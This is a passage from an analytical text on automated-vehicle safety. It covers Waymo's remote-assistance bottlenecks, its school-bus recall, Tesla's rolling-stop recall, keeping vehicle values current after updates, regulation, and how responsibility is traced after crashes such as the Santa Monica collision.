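On 4 July 2026, three days after the 30-second duty took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district after a fireworks display. Some stood idle so long that they had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and referred to "several" vehicles.

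Many people nearby lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a vehicle without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 vehicles at once. Either problem could explain what happened, but Waymo has not confirmed a cause. Hiring more agents would not help a vehicle that can't reach them.

Waymos were not the only cause of the gridlock. Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that the Golden Gate Bridge was closed and that more people came than expected, many by car. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, still asked the state to make companies prove in advance that they can keep traffic moving at large events. Waymo promised to learn from the night, but its statements to ABC7 and the San Francisco Chronicle described no specific changes.

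Sleeping passengers create a different kind of demand. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who dozed off on his way home and woke to find firefighters opening the door. There is no public count of such calls. If one in every 1,000 of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides ended with a passenger who took ten minutes to wake, this would occupy an average of about 0.4 operators at any time. If half of those cases fell within ten hours at the weekend, they would occupy three or four operators during those hours. A company can afford that many staff, and it should try hard to wake passengers before firefighters have to come.

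Other passengers need help immediately. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a man's account of sitting in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed its windscreen. He could not get customer service to move the car.

### What each remedy costs

Reducing the number of requests is the quickest way to shorten a queue. In the 1,000-vehicle case, 70 free agents would have no backlog if software could settle 300 of the questions. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule when it had far fewer vehicles and kept it as the fleet grew. Dropping the rule would remove a human check. The taxi workers' filing cites reports that some Waymos drove through dark junctions without stopping on the night of the power cut. If these reports are true, dropping the rule makes it more urgent to fix how the software handles dark signals.

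Priority rules cost much less. When 70 agents each take a minute per request, one becomes free about every second, so a vehicle blocking an ambulance need hardly wait if it goes to the front of the queue. Other vehicles then wait slightly longer. The company has to decide the order beforehand, and a reasonable one would be

1. vehicles in the way of emergency services, and passengers in danger;
2. vehicles blocking a junction, public transport or other robotaxis;
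3. vehicles stopped elsewhere in a traffic lane;
4. vehicles that have already parked.

The software must be able to recognise these situations, or let firefighters and passengers report them.

A vehicle also needs a safe fallback when it gets no answer. If the traffic lights at a junction are out, it could wait briefly and then treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull over before reaching it. A fallback is the only remedy that still works when the phone network fails. According to Smith, a vehicle that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition. The drawback is that vehicles will sometimes proceed on a wrong assumption or strand their passengers, and in heavy traffic there may be nowhere to pull over. A school bus with its signals on should remain an exception to any rule that lets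 a vehicle proceed without an answer.

Keeping reserve agents always on duty is expensive. Handling the surge without a backlog would take 125 agents, including 25 for ordinary requests. Having the extra 55 on duty at all times would mean employing about 231 more people full-time. Staff on call at home cost less, but if they need 20 minutes to log in, they will start just as the queue is clearing. Training customer-support staff to answer the simplest questions is probably a better compromise, if enough of them remain free to talk to passengers.

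Field crews have to move the vehicles that remote staff can't. If each of the 62 retrievals in December had taken 40 minutes, clearing them all within two hours would have required about 21 crews, most of which would have little to do on an ordinary day. Crews also get stuck in the same traffic. Firefighters and police do some of this work for free. Waymo knew of two vehicles that firefighters or police had moved during the power cut, while the city recorded at least four incidents. Vehicles without a steering wheel will be harder to move, since firefighters may need a tow truck.

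San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. A good exercise would replay the requests from the power cut with today's number of vehicles, then do so again with the phone network down. It should also test whether a named duty manager suspends the service as soon as waiting times pass a limit agreed in advance. In December, the suspension came almost an hour after requests rose, too late to prevent the worst of the disruption, because vehicles returning to the depot still had to cross the dark junctions.

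## Keeping the vehicle's values current after deployment

A vehicle can match the written record of its values on the day a regulator approves it and depart from that record a year later. This can happen in several ways:

- **The roads or laws change.** Software that nobody updates goes on following the old rule, as in the earlier example of the minimum gap for passing cyclists.
- **An update to one part of the software alters behaviour elsewhere.** Better predictions of what other drivers will do can change when the vehicle waits and when it goes.
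- **The company adopts a more assertive style.** In the earlier cyclist example, lowering the weight on legality from 0.6 to 0.5 was enough to send the vehicle across a solid line.
- **Society changes its mind.** Residents may decide that driverless cars should not use their street as a short cut, although the law and the software are the same as before.

A vehicle may behave wrongly because it is breaking its stated values or because it is following values that have become wrong. Engineers can fix the first problem, but only people with the authority to choose the values can fix the second. To find out which problem it has, a company can show a recording of the behaviour to the people who approved the written record of the values. The vehicle has a fault if they say it should not have acted that way, but if they say they intended the behaviour, the dispute is about the value itself.

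### The update that sent cars past school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo described the resulting defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a loading school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way.

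The cars' stated values still required them to wait for school buses and to avoid obstructing them, but the new predictions changed which requirement prevailed. Engineers who tested only the predictions might well have found them better than before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software widely |
| 22 September | A Waymo in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus |
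| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
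| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

The Atlanta car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, cites only one media report of this incident. But Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

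Waymo's fix makes its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, some of which may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

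Slow installation cannot explain most of the incidents NHTSA found. NHTSA (2026) opened the November query because most of them had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. If NHTSA's count includes the 12 citations, at least 13 incidents happened after that date.

The exact number of violations is confidential, and the published counts differ. The Austin district had documented 19 and Atlanta's schools six, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal. The radio station Talk1370 reports more than 20 in Austin alone in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

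NHTSA has not yet established why the violations continued. At least one had a different cause from the recalled fault, because the car in January stopped correctly and moved only after the remote agent answered. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review data on buses' light patterns. This suggests that the company doubted how well its cars recognised the lights.

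Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the fix worked, because the period includes the summer holidays and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that Austin's buses have automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. Still, a fall in citations may reflect a real improvement, and a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

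### Whether to keep driving during the repair

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but Waymo refused. In 2026 it was more cautious about two other faults. Its software could drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. Its cars could also enter closed construction zones on freeways, so it restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA notice.

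Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, so replacing its rides with human-driven ones might put more children at risk than the fault did. This is a good argument against shutting down the whole service, but a much weaker one against restricting it near bus routes for a few hours a day. Koopman mentions two other options, safety drivers in the cars and bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Any of these would have reduced the risk while Waymo found out whether its repair had worked.

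When the company decided on the recall, its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Comparing the cars with people is useful for estimating risk, but it changes the value from "always wait for a loading school bus" to "pass loading school buses less often than people do", which nobody outside the company had agreed to.

Waymo's claim that it does better than human drivers around stopped school buses is also hard to check. Austin has recorded thousands of illegal passes in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, but humans also drive the vast majority of the cars. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling the matter requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025),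 NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle.

### What a thousand clean encounters can prove

Suppose a company installs a fix and its cars then meet 1,000 stopped school buses without a violation. The fix looks like a success. But if the true violation rate were p, the chance of 1,000 clean encounters in a row would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is 0.3%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a day could still pass one illegally every three to four days.

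After n clean encounters, the rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. The table assumes 100 encounters per school day.

| Clean encounters | School days needed | Highest plausible rate | Violations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 3 a day |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 1 every 3.3 days |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.03% | 1 every 33 days |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% | 1 every 330 days |

With about 180 school days a year, the last row would take more than five years.

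If the old software passed 1% of stopped buses and the fix changed nothing, the chance of a thousand encounters without a failure would be about 1 in 23,000. A thousand clean encounters would still be strong evidence that the fix had reduced the failure rate by at least two-thirds, but not that it had eliminated the problem.

The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions, that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same. A thousand encounters on the same sunny streets are little evidence of how the vehicle will respond to a bus in fog. And if the company releases new software every 30 school days, no version accumulates more than 3,000 encounters, so road experience alone can never lower the limit below 0.1%, or one violation every ten school days.

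Koopman argues from the school bus incidents that if the faulty behaviour was new in autumn 2025, safety on earlier miles did not predict safety on later ones, because different software drove them. Waymo confirmed in its recall report that this fault appeared only with the August release. The company's 100 million earlier miles are still evidence about the many things the release did not change, but someone has to show which things those were.

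### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Tesla's recall of early 2022 also concerned cars that failed to stop where the law required, but in this case Tesla had deliberately programmed the behavior. Cars running Full Self-Driving Beta could roll through some junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph, only if speed limits were low, visibility was good, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Owners could choose between driving profiles, and "Assertive" was one of those that allowed rolling stops.

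After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk said there was no safety problem, because the cars merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued when the way was clear.

| | Waymo and school buses | Tesla and stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Wait for the bus | Roll through under set conditions |
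| Actual behaviour | Sometimes drove on | Rolled through as designed |
| What was wrong | The software broke the value | The company had chosen a value that conflicted with the law |
| Remedy | Find the cause and repair it | Remove the feature |
| Evidence that the remedy worked | Many encounters with buses | A check that the feature is off, and some tests |

Testing the cars against Tesla's own specification would not have exposed the problem, because they would have passed. Someone had to compare the specification with traffic law. Tesla's remedy, switching the feature off, was also far easier to verify than Waymo's. The cars might still miss a stop sign, but they would no longer be programmed to roll through one.

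A full stop protects pedestrians the car has failed to detect. It may protect no one when the junction is empty, and many human drivers roll through then, but a car can do so safely only if it has detected everyone nearby. Even if Musk was right about the risk, the exception was for a legislature to make, as Idaho's did in 1982 when it let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs.

### Learning on the road and revision from outside

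*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) distinguishes two ways a vehicle's conduct can come closer to human reasons after deployment.

In **implicit proximal updating**, the driver or the driving system learns from events on the road. After nearly hitting a car that braked suddenly, for example, either might learn to keep a longer distance. "Proximal" means close to the act of driving, and "implicit" means nobody orders the change.

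In **explicit distal updating**, someone responsible for the vehicle changes it on purpose from outside. A carmaker might send new software, a legislature might pass a new rule, or a driver might receive training. Calvert and colleagues consider vehicle designers and public authorities most important here because they can make deliberate improvements.

A manufacturer may correct a deployed vehicle after finding a problem itself or after outsiders notice it. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving, reported itself to NHTSA and corrected the fault. Tesla had allowed games on the central screen of moving cars since late 2020 and locked them only after press coverage led NHTSA to investigate.

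Calvert and colleagues also suggest building a safety buffer into the vehicle, since its software only approximates human reasons. A car programmed to leave cyclists 1.7 metres where the law requires 1.5 can tolerate small measurement errors. It will also stay legal if the minimum rises to 1.6 metres, but not if it rises to two.

Implicit updating is a less attractive way to keep values current. People learn bad lessons as easily as good ones, as the month-long studies of Level 2 drivers showed, and so would a car that adapted to the traffic around it. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, and software that learned local custom from them would have learned to pass it too.

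For now, cars that need regulatory approval are not supposed to learn through gradual training in the field, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker has to validate and assess again before releasing it under the software update rules in UN Regulation 156.

Local driving habits can still influence the vehicle's behaviour more slowly, when a company trains new versions on drivers' takeovers. Reviewers can catch this when deciding whether to approve each new version, but only if they compare its behaviour with the written values, as well as comparing its crash rate with the old version's.

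### Letting society state the goals

In work published from 2019 onwards, Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and Peter Werkhoven, researchers in the Netherlands, proposed separating what an intelligent system should achieve from how it achieves it. Society would state the ethical goals in a form a machine can use, which they call an ethical goal function. Engineers would be responsible for building a system that pursues those goals well. As people saw the results, they would revise the goals, and the system would follow the new ones. The researchers also suggested using virtual reality to let people experience the likely consequences before they approve a set of goals.

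A vehicle's goal function might contain the hard rules and weights from the cyclist example. A public body would publish it, and every manufacturer would use the same one. Tesla's rolling stop would then have required a visible change to a public document. A city that wanted wider gaps for cyclists could have one number changed for every fleet at once.

The proposal would have done little to prevent the school bus violations, because every plausible set of public goals would have required the car to wait. The error was in how the software combined a new prediction with an old rule about obstructing buses, and a company can make that mistake even when its goals are good. Stating the goals separately helps people replace outdated values, but they still need testing and monitoring to find values that the software implements incorrectly.

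A public body would also have to assign exact numbers to things like a cyclist's discomfort. If it leaves them vague, engineers will still end up choosing the numbers.

### Who gets a say, and who can refuse

| How the values change | Who is consulted | How often | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle or driver learns on the road | Nobody | Continuously | Nobody |
| The company updates the software | The company's own staff | At every release | The company, or a regulator, usually afterwards |
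| The law changes | Legislators and those who respond to consultations | Often after years | The legislature |
| Society revises a goal function | Depends on who runs the process | On a schedule, or after incidents | Nobody, unless the process includes a veto |

Consulting "society" about a vehicle's values leaves open whom to ask. A survey of the public would mostly reach people who drive, and they could outvote cyclists, wheelchair users and parents of children who take the bus. Consultation on a particular value should therefore give extra attention to the people who bear its risks. For school buses, that means school districts and bus drivers, who are also the first to notice violations.

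A yearly review is probably enough for most values. More frequent changes would be hard to test, and other road users would struggle to learn what to expect. Events such as a new traffic law, a serious crash or repeated violations of the same rule should trigger an immediate review.

The right to refuse is the weakest part of present arrangements. The Austin district could document violations and ask for a pause, but it could not order one, and Texas has barred local authorities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to suspend operations or avoid driving in certain conditions.

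It seems reasonable to let a local authority close particular places to a company's vehicles at particular times, after a set number of documented violations, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. California already lets emergency officials clear an area of automated vehicles, so the technical means exist. Giving every town a general veto would go too far, because vehicles would have to follow different values every few miles and a town might use its veto to protect local taxi firms.

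If a private owner declines an update, the vehicle keeps its old values. Owners should be free to refuse a new driving style, but not a change that the law requires.

### A procedure for changing a deployed vehicle

A company can manage both kinds of problem with one procedure.

1. **Turn each value into something measurable.** For school buses, this could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters, whatever the cause. NHTSA's request to Waymo used a suitably broad definition, which also covered buses preparing to load and buses that had just finished.
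2. **Monitor it, partly with outside data.** Cameras on the buses can reveal violations that the car's own software failed to recognise. The company should decide beforehand what result will trigger an investigation. For a school bus, one violation is enough. For passengers' comfort, it might be a steady trend over a month.
3. **Investigate departures.** Investigators first decide whether the vehicle broke the value or the value is outdated. If it broke the value, they look for more than one cause, and the company restricts operation where the risk is highest.
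4. **Get approval from the right person.** A named safety manager can approve a repair. A change to the value itself goes back to whoever had the authority to set it.
5. **Test the old behaviour again.** Engineers replay a fixed library of difficult scenes with every new version, including scenes that seem unrelated to the change. A replay of a car waiting for a loading bus might have exposed the fault in Waymo's August software before its release.
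6. **Release in stages.** A few vehicles get the update first, and the company compares them with the rest.
7. **Keep a way back.** The previous version stays ready to reinstall, with a list of what it does worse.

Staged release catches common faults well but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses a day, and 5% of its cars receive an update that makes them pass one bus in 100. Those cars would meet about five buses a day, so they would have a 61% chance of going ten school days without a violation. The company would do better to send the updated cars along bus routes with safety drivers aboard, and to rely mainly on replays.

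An urgent repair makes the choice harder, because the faulty software stays on the road for each extra day spent being careful. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Its chronology does not mention returning to the software from before August, which did not have this fault. Going back would have lost any other improvements in the new version, and the old version may have had dangerous faults of its own. Comparing the two versions is much easier if someone has prepared the comparison before the release.

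### What Regulation 185 adds

UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, would make parts of this procedure compulsory. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes its main duties after approval. A manufacturer must

- run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system;
- monitor continuously how its vehicles perform on the road, and report the results;
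- equip each vehicle to store safety data that authorities can inspect.

The accompanying guidance includes templates for these reports and thresholds for what counts as a "critical occurrence", according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the thresholds required a collision or an injury, none of Waymo's school bus violations would count as critical.

The choice of indicators has a similar weakness. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two warning signs, a short distance to the vehicle ahead and a short time to collision. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the results came from a database with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance would correctly identify the crash 88% of the time and time to collision 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures are useful signs of danger, but neither would detect a car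 illegally passing a loading school bus if the lane ahead was clear. Each important traffic rule therefore needs its own indicator.

Regulators are still working out how to apply the regulation. The United Kingdom has found requirements in it that it has no provision for assessing. The Netherlands has proposed that companies manage AI through an audited internal system, partly to avoid needing new approval for every model update. This would get urgent repairs onto the road sooner, but it would also leave the company to judge which updates are harmless, and Waymo's change to its predictions probably looked harmless beforehand. A sensible compromise would allow updates without new approval only if the company has replayed an agreed library of scenes and given the authority the results.

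Waymo's American cars would not need approval under Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the United States belongs instead to the agreement behind the parallel global rules, which contain a similar monitoring and reporting framework. American officials plan to publish those rules for public comment.

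## Establishing who is responsible after a failure

After a crash, people who ask who is responsible may want to know any of three things:

- who must pay compensation or face a penalty (legal liability);
- who did wrong, although they knew enough to act differently and could have done so (blame);
- who must find the cause and stop it from happening again (the duty to prevent a repeat).

The party who is liable for a failure, the one who is to blame and the one who must repair the fault may all be different. An insurer can be liable without having done anything wrong, and an engineer who joined the company last week can have a duty to repair a fault someone else introduced. The tracing condition, which doesn't settle who is liable, requires a person who understood the vehicle and knew that others could hold them to account. Without such a person, it is hard to blame anyone fairly or to rely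 on anyone to prevent a repeat.

### When nobody fits the role

A responsibility gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly take one of these roles. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004. He argued that we can justly blame people for a machine's conduct only if they could predict and control it, and that machines that learn are harder to predict and control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of gap.

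| Kind of gap | What it could look like with a vehicle |
|---|---|
| Culpability | A crash results from a combination of events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Nobody who built or used the vehicle can explain what it did |
| Public accountability | The official who approved the vehicle cannot explain its conduct to a court or parliament |
| Active responsibility | People do not know their duties, or cannot carry them out |

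A gap in active responsibility can exist long before a crash. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe, 11 Dutch driving examiners concluded that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the driver assistance in their cars. Carmakers, dealers and driving schools could all do this, but each can assume that another will.

Unclear responsibility can also cause crashes. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists who worried about drivers relying on a car that was designed on the assumption that they would intervene.

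Some philosophers deny that AI creates any new responsibility gap, and the Tempe crash partly supports them. Uber's software behaved in ways its operator could not predict, but people at Uber had chosen to disable the Volvo's emergency braking and to remove the second operator, and they could have chosen otherwise. Several people shared responsibility for the crash, though only the operator was in the car.

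### Blame on the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who could barely control the system. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed to those errors.

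The aftermath of the Tempe crash looks similar.

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Uber settles with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms |
| March 2019 | A county prosecutor finds no basis for charging Uber with a crime |
| September 2020 | Prosecutors announce a charge of negligent homicide against the operator |
| December 2020 | Uber agrees to transfer its self-driving division to Aurora and to invest $400 million in that company |
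| July 2023 | The operator pleads guilty to endangerment and receives three years' supervised probation |

Nobody who had made Uber's decisions about braking, staffing or supervision faced charges.

Elish's argument only partly fits this case. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive person could have braked in time, so some blame is fair. But her ability to keep watching the road also depended on the length of her shifts, a second person in the car and regular checks on her attention, all of which Uber controlled. Her conviction didn't improve any of these, as Uber had already changed them in 2018, almost five years before she pleaded guilty.

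### Is it fair to assign responsibility in advance?

Legislators can close some gaps by deciding beforehand who will be responsible. German law, for example, has long required a vehicle's owner to pay for injuries the vehicle causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

Holding the owner responsible for a crash is a fair way to compensate victims, because the owner can buy insurance and an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove which piece of software failed. It is not a fair basis for punishment, since the owner may have been unable to prevent the crash. It also does little to prevent a repeat if the owner cannot change the vehicle. Participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop similarly said that naming someone as liable does not make them ethically responsible, and that the underlying problem may persist.

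A defender of assigning responsibility in advance can reply that liability gives people a reason to acquire the ability they lack. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This reply is much stronger for companies than for drivers. A company that has to pay for crashes has a good reason to fit better sensors or hire more remote agents, while a driver can only try to watch more carefully, which people do badly for long periods.

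### Four legal designs

| Design | Who answers for the driving | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company, plus a licensed operator if no one in the vehicle is in charge | No; the government expects the full framework by late 2027 |
| Germany's law on autonomous driving | The owner, the manufacturer and a technical supervisor, each with separate duties | Yes, since July 2021 |
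| California's notices to companies | The company | Yes, since 1 July 2026 |

The driver's responsibility under Level 2 does not always protect the carmaker from liability. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot and had reached for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

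The British Act calls the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. They still have other duties, such as insuring the vehicle. The authorised company must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The immunity ends if the vehicle requests a takeover and the user does not respond within the time allowed. Under the assumptions used earlier for takeover times, about one driver in 600 would not act within ten seconds. Those drivers would become legally responsible again before they could control the car, so a court should ask whether the time allowed was long enough for the person and the situation.

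Germany requires driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor, which protects an employee from financial ruin but not from prosecution. A supervisor who approves a bad manoeuvre could easily become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. So could the remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Whether it would be fair to blame either of them would depend on what they could see and how long they had to decide.

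In California, a police officer who sees a driverless vehicle commit a moving violation can now issue the company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance." The company must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the California DMV then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem.

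The notice carries no fine, according to the website WheelFront, but a fine designed for motorists would hardly affect a large company, whereas a restriction changes where its vehicles drive. On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

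California's rules keep compensation separate from prevention. Companies must show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond. The DMV's power over permits pressures them to prevent another failure, but an officer has to observe a violation before issuing a notice. The DMV can also revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Covington.

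### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and video | What was visible, and when |
| Detections, predictions and planned paths | How the software classified the situation and what it was about to do |
| Exact software version and settings | Which design decisions were in effect |
| Mode changes and takeover requests | Who was driving, and how much time the driver had |
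| Driver monitoring | Whether the driver was able to respond |
| Remote messages, with images, times and the agent's identity | What the agent saw, and what they answered |
| Approvals and earlier warnings | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew |

A vehicle and its remote centre can automatically log all of this except the last row, which is the most important for tracing. Without a dated approval, a manager can say after a crash that the decision was someone else's. The earlier warnings must also be on record, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the manager knew enough to decide.

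Investigators need to know exactly which software version was driving. In its school-bus recall report to NHTSA, Waymo defined the faulty software by its release dates, from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November. Waymo's "5th Generation ADS" includes both the faulty and the repaired software, so an investigator who knew only the generation could not tell which had been driving.

Some of these records are already compulsory. UN Regulation 157 requires cars to log when the automation switches on or off and when it requests a takeover. German law requires the owner of a driverless vehicle to store 13 kinds of data, including the connection delay and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

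With these records, an investigator can apply the tracing condition as follows:

1. Reconstruct the event and mark each point where a different decision would have changed the outcome.
2. List everyone who made or could have made those decisions, including decisions taken months earlier.
3. For each of them, establish what they knew, what they could do and whether they had accepted the duty, using evidence from before the event.
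4. Judge each person by their weakest answer, and write "unknown" where there is no evidence.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

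1. The Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of the school, then turned left into 24th Street.
2. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door.
3. She went round the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.
4. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.
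5. She fell, then walked to the kerb.
6. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

The accounts differ on two points. The NTSB states that the girl reported minor injuries, whereas police said that first responders evaluated her and did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB places it in a queue at a stop sign. The second difference affects who else might share the blame, because waiting at a stop sign is legal.

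Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was going under 6 mph when it hit the girl. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph "in this same situation". This is a real advantage in braking, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going at 17 mph before braking. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough, given the time of day and the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

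Two miles per hour could have been enough to prevent the collision. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed:

- slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253;
- stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225.

If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped just short of her. This margin is approximate because the speeds are approximate.

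The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact, where it rose to 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) considers it likely that the car had been speeding moments earlier, but the published figures don't establish this. The car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. It could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking with a gentle acceleration of only about 1 m/s². The car's speed log would show whether it had been speeding, but the log is not public.

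| Person or body | What they knew | What they could have done | Whether they had accepted the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of the girl's car | Unknown whether they saw the Waymo | Perhaps let her out elsewhere | Ordinary duty of care for a passenger |
| Remote agent | Unknown whether the car sent any request before impact | Probably nothing in the time available | Yes, for help after a collision |
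| Waymo's engineers and safety managers | The car's route passed a school; unknown whether they had studied hidden children there | Set a lower speed, or avoid the street at drop-off time | The company operates the car; unknown which person approved its behaviour there |
| California DMV | Unknown what it had examined about school zones | Restrict or suspend the permit | Yes, for permits |
| City and school | Probably the usual traffic at drop-off time | Extend the 15 mph zone or rearrange drop-offs | For the street and the pupils, not for the car |
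| NHTSA | Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses | Ask earlier about children near schools | Yes, for vehicle defects |

The remote agent is the nearest human in the control chain but the least plausible person to blame, since nobody could have answered a request in the second or so before impact. Waymo's staff had the most knowledge and the most power to change the outcome. According to the company's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car was within its operational design domain, which means somebody at Waymo had decided that it could drive there at that time of day.

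Tracing requires finding the person responsible and establishing what they understood. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies school zones, how its cars detect groups of children, how often each car had driven through a school zone, and what relevant changes it had made in the past three years. It also asked for video of the collision alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where others would go. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The company's senior director of safety signed the letter, but that is not evidence that the director approved the car's speed before the crash.

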